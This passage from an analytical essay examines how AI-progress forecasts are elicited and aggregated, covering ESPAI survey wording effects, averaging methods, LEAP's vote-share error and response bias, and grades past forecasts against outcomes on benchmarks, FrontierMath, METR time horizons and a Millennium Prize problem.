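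Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He reviewed 18 months of progress and found that reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have worked pretty well. This is compatible with the long list of misses, because a forecast that comes true three months late counts as a miss but is still very useful to someone deciding what to prepare for. Under Todd's rule, Amodei's six-month forecast had until September 2026 at the latest to come true. By then it was roughly right for AI companies but still wrong for most others.

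Longer forecasts are harder to adjust, because the rule can be extended in two ways. "Two years" means two to six years if leaders are late in proportion to the time they name, but two to three if they are late by up to a year whatever they name. Eighteen months of results are too few to show which is right. The students' computer exercise favours the wider range, though an hour's homework is weak evidence about artificial general intelligence. Buehler and colleagues gave half the students a deadline of one week and half a deadline of two. Those with one week predicted they would take 3.9 days and took 4.3, while those with two weeks predicted 7.9 and took 9.1, so the predicted time doubled and the delay tripled.

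## How question wording and the choice of respondents change the answer

Company leaders choose the wording of their own forecasts, so listeners have to guess what they meant. Amodei, for example, never said whose code AI would be writing. Survey organisers can avoid this by defining their terms and asking everyone the same question. But researchers' answers depend heavily on details of wording that shouldn't matter, and they may also depend on which researchers reply.

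### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks some ESPAI respondents about automating every task (HLMI) and others about automating every occupation (full automation of labour). In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, the two combined forecasts reached 50% at least 69 years apart.

| ESPAI round | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45 years away) | 2136 (120 years away) | 75 years |
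| 2022 | 2060 (37 years away) | 2164 (142 years away) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (24 years away) | 2116 (93 years away) | 69 years |

The dates for HLMI and full automation of labour contradict each other. An occupation is either a set of tasks or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation could arrive before HLMI, if the hardest tasks are ones that nobody does for a living, but it can't arrive decades later. Anyone with consistent beliefs would give full automation at least as high a chance as HLMI of arriving by any given year. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents shouldn't hold different beliefs.

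The answers about tasks contain a smaller contradiction. In 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI was 24 years, but the forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years. Few individuals contradicted themselves, since most people who forecast HLMI were not asked about the prize problems.

Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the big gap, and a former AI Impacts employee examines them in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption of no "major negative disruption" to science, so researchers who expected a war or a pandemic might have given later dates for full automation. But this would explain the gap only if respondents read the question very closely and expected a disruption that would delay AI by decades, which COVID-19 certainly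 didn't do.

Respondents may instead have forecast when firms will replace their workers. Both questions told them to consider only feasibility, but "full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens in workplaces. If so, researchers expect firms to keep hiring people for decades after machines could do every job better and for less money. Or respondents may have thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical. In that case, they were predicting that robotics will need more than fifty years to match the human hand, even with the help of extremely capable AI.

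The former employee's best guess is that the gap has something to do with what people imagine a "task" to be, which earlier survey questions may have influenced. The HLMI group first forecast four items from the list of 39 tasks, which includes folding laundry and assembling LEGO. The other group first forecast four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Their most common choices were computing and mathematical jobs, so many of them had just been thinking about how hard work like their own would be to automate. AI Impacts could test this explanation with its existing data. It chose each person's four tasks at random, so if the examples matter, people who got harder tasks should have given later dates for HLMI.

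"Researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" and "researchers expect it by 2116" are both fair summaries of the 2023 survey, but the public has mostly heard the first. In the AI Impacts post announcing the 2022 results, Grace wrote that the headline date was "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation. Most people who cite the surveys also leave out those answers, usually without saying so.

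### Asking for a year or for a probability

The dates also depend on whether respondents name years or give probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports both groups' median answers from 2023 before any curves are fitted to them.

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
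| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

People asked for the year when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing typically named one 20 years away. People asked for the probability of HLMI after a given number of years typically answered 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years, the longest period they were asked about. After curve fitting, the estimated wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second.

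The effect also occurs with nearer, clearly defined events. Respondents asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople within 50 years typically answered 90%. Of those asked instead when the chance would reach 90%, more than 85% gave a date less than 50 years away.

Nobody knows which question format produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. Their 2047 date is a compromise between two groups whose answers differ by a factor of two because they responded in different formats.

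AI Impacts tried a third approach, which asked about past progress instead of the future. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If a researcher joined five years ago and thinks the area has covered a fifth of the distance, the remaining four fifths will take 20 more years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the direct HLMI forecast of 24 years and far from the 93 years forecast for full automation. This method assumes that progress continues at a constant speed, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

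### From answers to a single curve

AI Impacts turns these answers into one date in three steps. First, it removes answers that make no sense, such as a higher probability that AI will be able to fold laundry by 2033 than by 2043. In 2023, 206 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, and AI Impacts dropped 555 such answers out of about 17,800.

Next it fits a curve to each person's three points. The height of the curve in any year is the person's estimated probability that the milestone will be feasible by then. AI Impacts uses gamma distributions, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, and chooses the two numbers that minimise the total squared error:

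Σ (stated probability − probability on the curve)²

Finally, it takes the average height of all the curves in each year and finds the year when this average reaches 50%.

A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski noticed that when the fit is bad, the curve tends to match two of the points and miss the third. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which means odds hundreds of times higher. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points, but this hardly changed the combined result.

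A more serious problem is that every fitted curve eventually rises to 100%. A respondent who gives full automation a 0% chance within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50 has expressed no opinion about the 22nd century, or about whether full automation will ever happen, but the curve still implies a date. The 2116 estimate is therefore largely an extrapolation, and the former AI Impacts employee is comfortable rounding it to "maybe never".

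How the answers are averaged affects the result more than how the curves are fitted. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 32%, but the median is 5%. In the ESPAI data, a minority who give high probabilities similarly pull up the mean for early years, and a minority who give low probabilities pull it down for late years, so the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it.

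Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000. AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years, so about three such answers among nearly 400 are enough to produce that mean.

Another option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme predictions more influence. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method directly because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that they would dominate the result. But he estimated that the ordinary mean treats the data roughly as if nobody had gone below 10% or above 90%, which is odd because the survey asks half its respondents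 for the years by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance.

Adamczewski's own version takes the median and pools the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight for each.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

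(His rerun of the old method gives 2110 for full automation, where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

2073 should not replace 2047 as the date that researchers believe in. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it mostly for convenience. Pooling the two questions is reasonable if both are noisy measurements of one belief, but if respondents were picturing different things, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

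His more useful change was to show how far researchers disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, and by 2103 from 25% to 100%. On full automation of labour by 2100, most of the fitted curves cluster near either 0% or 100%, so an average of 50% around that time describes almost nobody's view. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% years instead of a single date, so that people can at least see that the forecast is uncertain.

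### A vote share published as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made a different mistake with LEAP. Experts predicted that the "rapid" scenario would get 23% of the vote, and the institute published that figure as the chance of rapid progress. LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

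Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. People who expected AI to stall therefore had no option that fitted, and the list of scenarios may have nudged everyone towards predicting faster progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already happened. As Bouchard pointed out, nobody can tell how much the list influenced the answers without trying a second version of the question.

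Six days later, Bouchard added that the published numbers didn't seem to be probabilities. Election forecasters distinguish vote shares from probabilities. For example, a candidate they expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

The size of the error depends on how the panel would vote. Suppose a panellist expects, on average, that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. If the whole panel would agree on the right scenario, the expected share equals the probability of rapid progress, and "a 23% chance" is correct. But if 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, and 20% would choose it otherwise, the probability is only 5%. If p is the probability of rapid progress, the expected share is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which equals 23% when p is 5%.

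Murphy at first defended the original description. Asking about the panel's future votes lets the institute score answers and reward accurate ones, and Murphy thought the results could still be treated as probabilities. Bouchard and another critic continued to object, and by December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report and its announcement. The AGI question in LEAP's eighth wave avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

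### Who answers

Critics of ESPAI have mostly worried about the people who don't reply. One reader raised non-response bias under Grace's January 2024 summary, arguing that many AI researchers aren't concerned about risks from AI and may not have opened the survey. Scientific American headlined its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace replied at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

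Part of her reply is that ESPAI's 15% response rate in 2023 was normal for such a large survey. She compares it with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which reached over 4,000 AI researchers but had a response rate of 4%. This comparison is less reassuring than it looks. For an average, the error from non-response is

(1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

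If nonrespondents expect HLMI ten years later than respondents do, the estimate from a survey with a 15% response rate will be 8.5 years too early, and the estimate from one with a 4% response rate will be 9.6 years too early. Nearly quadrupling the response rate therefore removes only about one year of error. The error depends much more on how much respondents and nonrespondents disagree than on the response rate.

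To prevent such a difference, AI Impacts wrote individually to every author it could find from six venues, and its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also tested payment on two groups of about 1,000 researchers each. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Paying people helps because it brings in researchers with no particular interest in the subject.

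In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey, up from 73% in 2022. Grace argues that if unconcerned researchers were avoiding questions about extinction, many would have quit when they came to one. But about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could have looked through three pages, the last of which mentions extinction. Grace thinks most of them left before reaching that page.

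AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers. People who did their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others did. Correcting for their lower response rate would move the average forecast about a year earlier.

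Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. This is Grace's best evidence, and it is a good answer to the charge that the figure was 5% because worried people were more likely to take the survey. It doesn't directly address the predicted dates, since someone who has never worried about AI's effects may still be enthusiastic about its progress and more inclined to answer a survey about it.

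Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, which they take as a sign that people with an agenda didn't dominate the sample. It also means that more than nine in ten probably worked out much of their answer on the spot, which may be why the wording affects them so much. A panel of people who think about timelines for a living might give steadier answers, but the organisers would have to worry far more about how they chose the panel.

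### Who becomes an AI researcher

Even if every author replied, ESPAI would still cover only people who chose to work on AI. Someone who thought in 2015 that neural networks were a dead end probably went into another field. Sarma and colleagues list this selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts once estimated that it makes the field's forecasts two decades too early, which is a much larger error than any Grace has found from non-response. Payments and reminders can't fix this bias because the survey isn't sent to people who chose other fields.

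The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts on its early questions. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. So being a computer scientist seems to make little difference among people who follow AI closely enough to join a panel on it, though people with that much interest in AI may tend to predict earlier dates.

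The differences are much bigger when the comparison is with the general public, as in the survey of Anthropic's staff by Sacher and colleagues. But researchers could expect faster progress than the public either because optimists go into AI or because researchers know more about it. A survey of opinions can't show which explanation is right, so the forecasts have to be checked against what eventually happens.

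### Changes between rounds

Most of these problems affect the forecast dates more than the changes in those dates between rounds. If a question leads people to give dates that are too early in one round, it will probably do so in the next, provided that the wording and the kind of respondent stay the same. ESPAI's rounds are therefore more useful together than separately. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so that survey doesn't fit into the series.

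The shift between 2022 and 2023 holds up well. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, but these changes are consistent, because both shortened the expected wait by about 35%. The shift is also statistically significant for both questions among people who named years. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample. Newcomers whom ChatGPT attracted to the field can't explain the shift either, because everyone AI Impacts invited had published in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. Researchers who were already in the field seem to have changed their minds.

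Forecasts did not shift so clearly between 2016 and 2022. The expected wait for HLMI fell by 18%, but the wait for full automation rose by 18%. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts included in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Whether researchers seemed to be growing more or less optimistic about progress therefore depended on which question a reader looked at. AI Impacts summed up the 2024 round as "sooner than we thought". Since the questions have hardly changed, a shift that appears in both of them would deserve more trust than either date.

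## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

People have been forecasting what AI will be able to do for more than sixty years, so many forecasts can now be checked. The famous early ones predicted human-level AI far too soon. Most of the recent forecasts of particular abilities gave dates that were too late.

### Early predictions

In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that people can do. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. By 1985, the end of Simon's twenty years, computers could not yet beat the world chess champion.

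Simon's and Minsky's forecasts are remembered because they were so bold, but they are a poor guide to what the field believed. Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the answers as 1% for ten years, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to only 62%, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. Either way, about seven in ten of the answers were for fifty years or longer.

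By 2006, researchers had become much more pessimistic. At a Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people answered a survey question about when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41% said it would never happen. Even enthusiasts could be too cautious. The typical estimate among 21 attendees at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence was that AI would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds in 2030, but by 2023 GPT-4 was doing well on tests of expert knowledge.

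Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known attempt to study the early record as a whole, collecting 95 predictions of human-level AI and publishing an analysis in 2012. They concluded that experts contradicted one another, and that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. People still often cite this as a reason to ignore experts on AI, but AI Impacts warns that the analysis contained errors, which leave the comparison with non-experts in doubt. Even without the errors, the comparison would be weak evidence, because non-experts may have got their dates from experts. Most of the collected predictions were also ones that people chose to make in public, and AI Impacts thinks such statements give somewhat earlier dates than surveys do.

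### Grading the 2016 and 2022 surveys

The 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI are easier to grade because both asked about the same 32 specific milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander decided, with the help of judges, which of them AI had reached and when. The table gives some of his results, along with two mathematical milestones that AI has reached since then. Each forecast is the median year for a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

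| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
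| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The 2016 panel's forecasts looked very good in 2023. Alexander counted six milestones that the panel had expected too early and six that it had expected too late. His own table seems to contain seven or eight that it had expected too early, but the errors still don't lean strongly either way. Only the Angry Birds result fell outside the panel's 90% confidence range.

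The 2022 panel's forecasts looked very poor. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached, and the panel's date was too late for all nine. AI could already handle poker, sorting programs and the grouping of unfamiliar objects when the survey went out, yet respondents put these three to five years in the future. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and reached five more milestones, which the panel had forecast would take four, five, five, nine and ten years. Even if respondents took the first three for trick questions, that would not explain these later errors.

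Nine out of nine overstates the case, though, because Alexander was grading in 2023 and the earliest date the 2022 panel gave for any milestone was 2024. No milestone could have been late by then, so the only errors he could find were milestones that arrived early.

More tellingly, respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. If the panel had been well calibrated, we'd expect at most about three of the 32 milestones to arrive that early, but eight had already done so within a year. One product accounted for most of the surprise, however, so this is weaker evidence against the panel than it seems.

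The panel was also bad at predicting the order of the milestones. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, and moving all the dates earlier wouldn't improve it. The 2022 respondents expected the Angry Birds milestone to come first.

### Naming a fixed distance

Alexander's explanation for the contrast is that many respondents don't really forecast a date. They choose a number of years that seems to fit the task's difficulty, such as three for something easy and fifty for something very hard, and would give the same number whenever they were asked. If AI can first do a task in 2023, the answer "seven years" is right when given in 2016 but six years too late when given in 2022. People have long joked that fusion power is always thirty years away, and Charles Platt made the same observation about AI.

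Forecasts moved later by a median of three years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Respondents therefore seem to have been about halfway between having fixed dates in mind, which would have meant no change, and always thinking each capability was the same number of years away, which would have moved forecasts six years later. The forecast for history essays, for example, moved from 2023 to 2025, while a six-year shift would have moved it to 2029.

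The hypothesis fits forecasts of human-level AI less well. If researchers always placed HLMI a fixed number of years away, their forecast date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. Instead, it hardly changed, and after ChatGPT's release it moved much earlier.

Forecasts for three milestones also moved much earlier between 2016 and 2022, against the general trend. The forecast date moved 29 years earlier for producing publishable theorems, 24 years for the Putnam mathematics competition, and 14 years for writing a best-selling novel. Alexander treats these as outliers that distort the average, but they are worth attention in hindsight because the 2016 forecasts for the two mathematical milestones turned out to be badly wrong.

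The Putnam is a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and even strong students often score close to zero. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. So the 2016 forecast was about 26 years too late, and the 2022 forecast only a year or two.

It is harder to say when AI could first prove theorems worthy of a top journal. In early 2026, public models began to prove minor theorems that working mathematicians could use, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. In August, a ChatGPT model spent three weeks on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which it had chosen because it estimated at least a 50% chance of settling each one. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It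 Can Solve?* (2026) reports that all of its proofs have since been checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that nobody had been testing different models on the same open problems, so we don't know when AI first became capable of such results. If it was in about 2026, the 2016 panel's forecast was 40 years too late and the 2022 panel's was 11 years too late.

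The 2022 respondents therefore revised their forecasts most where the earlier panel had been most wrong. They revised in the right direction, though their revisions on theorems were too small.

### Three scored contests

Surveys like ESPAI may pay people for answering, but they don't pay them for being right. Several organisers have since run forecasting contests with narrower questions and clear scoring.

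Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned one of the first contests to forecast AI benchmark scores. In the summer of 2021, professional forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the following years. AI could then solve about 7% of MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022. The forecasters were also too low on MMLU, predicting 57% when the actual score was 67.5%. They were close on a video-recognition test and slightly too high on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tricks. In the second year of results, in 2023, the forecasts for MATH and MMLU were much closer, though progress was still a little faster than expected.

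The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was much larger. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts in various fields, answer 172 questions about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The forecasters went through four stages of individual and group work. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on those questions.

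Four of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks or competitions. The table lists the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each one. The figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
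| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. These odds exaggerate the forecasters' failure because the four results were not independent; all of them depend on how fast language models improved. The table is better read as showing one large error than four, since a forecaster who misjudged that pace would have got all four wrong.

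The AI Digest survey for 2025 had the opposite result. Its 421 respondents had mostly come across it on X or in the AI Digest's newsletter, so they don't represent any particular group. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and people accuse groups like this of believing the hype. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the scores at the end of the year.

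| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good. Respondents predicted about 95% of the improvement on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 74% on OSWorld and 57% on Cybench, and they overestimated the improvement only on SWE-bench. Part of the Cybench error was about what companies would disclose, because some respondents expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

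These respondents may have done so much better than the XPT participants because they were forecasting one year ahead from a recent score, which is easier than forecasting three years ahead. Only about half of the survey was about benchmarks, and respondents had a more mixed record on the other half, which covered real-world effects such as AI companies' revenue.

The benchmark forecasting success of respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 doesn't show that they were right about HLMI. Respondents who expected it later gave lower benchmark forecasts and turned out to be about equally accurate. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise fast and still think human-level AI is decades away, as Ege Erdil does, if they think the scores are a poor measure of progress towards it.

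### LEAP's first results

LEAP began collecting forecasts in summer 2025, and a few are already out of date. The clearest example concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI launched in late 2024, when AI could solve about 2% of the problems. A mathematician who later wrote problems for its hardest tier recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that people expected the test to stay hard for AI for years and thought machines would not score above 5%.

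In LEAP's survey, the median expert expected AI to score 75% in 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. 23% of the experts expected AI to reach 90% by then. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most and expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026, which exceeded most of the experts' forecasts for 2030 more than four years early.

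The panel did no better on programming. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made from programming-contest problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% very soon afterwards. But a reader pointed out below the post that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three, so the jump in ability was smaller than the jump in score. Todd gives an even higher figure for the end of 2025, 53%, so the forecast was wrong in any case.

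The most recent example is a forecast of METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a given rate of success. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert predicted that the longest horizon by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

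The experts' forecast was a sensible one. METR's long-run finding was that horizons double about every seven months, and there were 8.4 months left in the year:

1.5 hours × 2^(8.4 / 7) ≈ 3.4 hours

The experts' median matches the result of this calculation, though they may not have done it. Horizons have doubled roughly every four months since 2024, however, and using that rate gives 6.4 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October 2026 he thought his forecast was on track.

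Todd attributes his own misses to this choice. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. The most accurate forecasters had given the faster trend more weight. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an extremely rapid takeoff, and many people dismissed it as science fiction. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario. By that estimate, the scenario was too fast but still closer than most experts' forecasts, which were too slow.

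### The Millennium Prize Problems

Forecasters have been most wrong about mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems. A human, Grigori Perelman, solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in work he released from 2002. In August 2026, *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (Trefethen, 2026) described the other six as still open. In September, AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

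In December 2024, ESPAI asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem of this kind. Todd reports that the median answer, from more than 1,000 researchers, was about 2054, or around thirty years away. AI solved one 21 months later. A year before the December 2024 question, the combined forecast for the same sort of problem had been 27 years. As Alexander suggested, these respondents do seem to have been giving a fixed number of years, which was thirty for a task that is "hard but not impossible".

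LEAP's panellists gave earlier dates. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median estimates as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The other groups largely agreed.

Those numbers look much like a forecast that ignores AI. Mathematicians had solved one of the problems in the 25 years since the prize began. If solutions keep arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within t years is

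1 − e^(−t/25)

If the old rate is assumed to continue from September 2025, with AI contributing to whatever is solved, the result is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians for the first two dates were about the same as these figures, and many of the less optimistic panellists did argue that the problems had long resisted human effort.

The Clay Institute's rules help explain the lowest of these forecasts, though not those of the ESPAI respondents. The rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding the prize, and for the Poincaré conjecture the gap was more than seven. Many panellists thought this made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. To that extent they were forecasting the institute's procedures rather than AI's abilities, and the question could still formally resolve as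 "no" for 2027.

A single miss at these odds would be weak evidence against LEAP's panel, as with Fermi's 10%. But this miss is in the same direction as those on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon.

The panellists' written reasons are more informative than their numbers. Optimists cited the gold medals at the mathematical olympiad and rapid progress on FrontierMath, and said that mathematics suits AI because proofs can be checked. They also cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems and might do so within a year and a half. Pessimists mostly left this statement out or dismissed it as corporate talk. Some of them thought that the current kind of AI could never solve one, because the problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs". One mathematician objected that gifted teenagers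 solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium Prize Problem can take a whole career.

The mathematician was describing a real difference, and it was reasonable to think it would matter. Todd thought so too, and gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights. Several pessimists added that AI could then solve fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, which Epoch AI designed to be so hard that AI might not solve some of them for decades. By May 2026, a Google system had solved 23 of 48, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). The hint from DeepMind was good evidence, although OpenAI announced the solution.

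Other groups of forecasters were no closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38% in November 2025. A smaller group of 17 users gave a median of December 2035 for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024), though that question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd found very few people who had predicted the progress in mathematics. One was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose July 2025 forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

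### Researchers against everyone else

On the XPT's four AI results, the experts gave two and a half times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. That may not mean technical knowledge beats general forecasting skill when the subject is AI, because the experts did worse than the superforecasters on the same tournament's questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines for taking carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

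Experts may expect more progress in their own field than other people do. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate for hydrogen, where it wasn't. Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters.

Superforecasters were the most wrong about AI in 2022, and they seem to have changed their minds the most since then. In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, they predicted a slightly longer METR time horizon for the end of the year than the experts did, and they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years earlier.

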